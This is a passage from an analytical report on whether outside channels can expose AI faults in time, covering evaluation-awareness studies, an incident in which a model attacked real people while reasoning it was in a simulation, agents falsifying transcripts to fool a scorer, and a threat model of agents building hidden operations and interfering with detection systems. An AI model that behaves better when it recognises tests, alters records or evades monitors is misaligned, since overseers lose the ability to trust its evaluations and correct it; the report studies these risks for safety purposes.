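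A model that considers whether it is being tested has not necessarily concluded that it is, and may not act differently if it does. Anthropic has a narrower measure, in which an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a second model scores how far awareness of a test shaped what the audited model did. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored high enough to connect this awareness with a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic says little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Anthropic had warned in its August risk report that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

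The evidence on how much this changes behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong contributor, peralice (2026), tried a task that tempts a model to cheat. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of attempts, and in 7% when the instructions included a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose cheating rate went from 57% to 53%.

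This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the new model also did far better than others on peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, then cheated on an ordinary coding task that happened to have a scoring flaw. If the result holds up, the model's good test scores overstate how much it has improved.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use and found that all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured made a large difference, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. For instance, a model that thinks it is being tested for persistence might ignore a warning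 that it would respect in real work.

This finding suggests that some safety tests are too pessimistic. However, OpenAI can count only the failures in real use that it recognises, so the true gap may be smaller. Neither study provides a fixed correction for test scores, since the gap seems to depend on the model and on what it believes about the test.

A model's false belief that it is being tested can also be dangerous. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the AISI incident, in which the model had tried to attack real people through software they relied on. In simulated repeats of the incident, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of a simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results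 in other companies' models. A bad test result is therefore more informative than a good one, and the researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes everything as simulated.

A good test result could be weak evidence of safety if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, recognises 96% of tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. It would then misbehave in 0.02 × 0.04, or 0.08%, of tests. An evaluator would need about 3,700 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, compared with about 150 if the model could not recognise tests. This is a worst case, because AISI's 96% figure counts cases in which the model considered the possibility that it was being tested, and AISI did not find that this made the model behave well.

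Outside evaluators are at least as exposed to this problem as the developer. Their independence protects them from the company's incentives, but their scenarios can look just as artificial to the model. If the developer and three outside groups all run recognisable tests, they may all get the same misleading result, so their four passes don't count as independent evidence. The developer can check its tests against records of real use, as OpenAI did, or examine the model's internals, as Anthropic did, but most outsiders can do neither.

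Users and reporters don't have this difficulty, because they see how a product behaves in ordinary use. Investigators of a real incident avoid some of it too, but the evidence they examine may have been altered. In the Hugging Face case, METR found falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people, but the investigators still didn't learn of the wider effort to manipulate records until the fifth of their six days.

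AISI expects the evidence to become scarcer. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the institute's tests that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Whether there would be time to correct the fault

Yudkowsky and Soares think there would be no time to catch and correct a dangerous failure in a superintelligence. Engineers usually make a technology safe by trial and error, but developers can safely do this only with an AI that could not overpower people if a test went wrong. Such an AI's good behaviour is weak evidence about how an AI that could take control would behave. The methods that worked on weaker systems would have to work on the first attempt with a sufficiently powerful one, because nobody could try again if they failed.

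People can correct a distant machine only while their means of correcting it still works. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* opens with the example of Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in 1975. Engineers could repair its software by radio. In 1982 they sent an update to help its ageing battery, but the update overwrote the data the lander needed to point its antenna at Earth, and they never regained contact.

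The computer scientist Boaz Barak objects to this picture in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. He writes that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss accidents with reactors and spacecraft, but not the many reactors that worked and the crews that returned safely. Leaving those out makes sense only if there is a single threshold beyond which everything is lost, and Barak doesn't think experience with AI so far suggests one. If the danger instead grew gradually, AI systems would cause more and more failures long before one could kill everybody.

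Yudkowsky answers that even with gradual progress, developers at some point pass from failures they can learn from to a situation in which "failure kills the observer", so they have to use what they learned before that point to predict what happens after it. The logic is correct, but it doesn't show how hard the prediction is. If the last safe system closely resembles the first dangerous one, lessons from the former may well carry over. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven, arguing that it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Outside channels can provide evidence mainly on the last of these.

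The Hugging Face attack is consistent with both views, because both predict that weaker systems will fail in public. In August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said that in her personal view the attack was a major warning shot, and possibly the last. Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, it felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

Cotra fears that agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, interfere with the systems meant to detect them and draw in newer models. Meanwhile, the company would hand over more and more of its work. The agents could eventually control AI development at a time when governments and armies depend on AI. Cotra expected that within about six months agents would be capable of setting up a hidden operation, but not of a takeover. She doubted that another warning would be as clear, because later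 agents might hide their tracks and companies might play down what they found.

Cotra's "more than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and every later step requires many people to miss or ignore what is happening. METR had also judged, after reviewing four companies, that agents could not yet make a rogue operation very robust. Still, Cotra had read far more of the evidence than most commentators. If she is right about the six months, most outside channels are too slow. With a median exposure delay of five years, only about 7% of faults are exposed within six months.

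The best-developed argument that there will be more time comes from computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are still considered normal technology. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan predicts that the transformative effects will take decades and concludes that, on catastrophic risk, "we have work to do but we're on track".

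Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend a policy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to cope with whatever goes wrong instead of trying to rule out one particular disaster. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argue that drastic measures based on the fear of superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

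Resilience is a good answer to any scenario with many steps, since someone can intervene at each one. Outside channels help by revealing faults, which a society can't correct until it knows about them. But slow adoption by hospitals, banks and schools offers little protection against a failure inside an AI company, which can use a new model long before its customers can. If research there is moving 1.9 times as fast, a fault that stays hidden for a year can persist through nearly two years of progress at the old rate. The case for gradual correction is therefore weaker for models in internal use than for products that spread through the economy.

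People unsure which side is right can still support better access for evaluators and better protection for whistleblowers. Both would reduce uncertainty, as Narayanan and Kapoor want, and would have few downsides if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

### Who acts on a warning

AI developers and governments responded to the incidents of 2026. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cybersecurity tests. OpenAI has increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites the recent disclosures in raising the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but Anthropic still released both models.

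Most of these changes address the conditions that let the agents get out more than why they tried to. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She calls for common rules, "enforced uniformly and fairly". Without them, a company that slows down to study its models' motives may lose ground to one that doesn't.

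People may also disagree about whether an event was a warning or just a minor bug that is easy to patch. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in 2023, the writer Gwern remarked that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", according to a comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a related problem that they call the Lemoine effect, after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Somebody raises an alarm too early, others rightly dismiss it, and people are then less likely to listen when the concern is justified.

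*Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers several disasters that might prompt action against superintelligence, including an AI-caused pandemic and attacks on critical infrastructure. It concludes that, quite plausibly, none would lead to an adequate response. This is a judgement about events that have not happened, and the paper sets a high bar for an adequate response. But the Robodebt case shows how slowly a government can act even on a fault that is much easier to understand.

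### Four kinds of failure

The five premises fail more often for some kinds of fault than for others. The ratings in the last column are rough judgements based on the cases and evidence so far.

| Failure | Weakest premise | Channel with a realistic chance | Prospect of exposure in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal error rates in a product | The developer or a government acts | External audits, sometimes by journalists | Good |
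| Harm to users | Someone can recognise and prove the fault | Journalists, helped by users, families and lawsuits | Good if the harm is common, fair if it is rare |
| Concealed misbehaviour in internal use | The signs reach someone outside, or an insider willing to speak | Insiders and embedded evaluators; occasionally a victim | Poor to fair |
| A sudden, irreversible event | Exposure comes before irreversible harm | None once it begins; insiders and embedded evaluators beforehand | Poor |

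Auditors have well-tested methods for finding unequal error rates. For example, they can put the same questions to a chatbot in different dialects and compare the answers. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem here, because a model has no obvious reason to hide that it handles one dialect better than another. Delay harms people, but the fault can still be repaired. The more common obstacles are that the maker denies the fault, as with COMPAS, or that customers keep using the old version, as with Epic's sepsis model.

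When AI harms users, reporters can establish that something is wrong, as they did with ChatGPT, but the company holds the records that could show how often it happens. A court can order the company to disclose them, so lawsuits may reveal more about these harms than more tests would.

When AI agents used inside a company conceal their misbehaviour, discovery may depend on luck, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked a company that noticed them. An embedded evaluator could look for such activity without waiting for a victim, and an insider could report it, but both need records that the agents have not altered and enough freedom to disclose what they find. Short visits by evaluators are unlikely to be enough when one company has hundreds of millions of transcripts.

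Audits, journalism and whistleblowers can help prevent a sudden, irreversible failure only by revealing weaker signs beforehand, such as an unexplained change in a model's behaviour during training or a monitor that doesn't cover some agents. If there are no such signs, or nobody can interpret them, the only remaining protection is to require the developer to show that a system is safe before running it.
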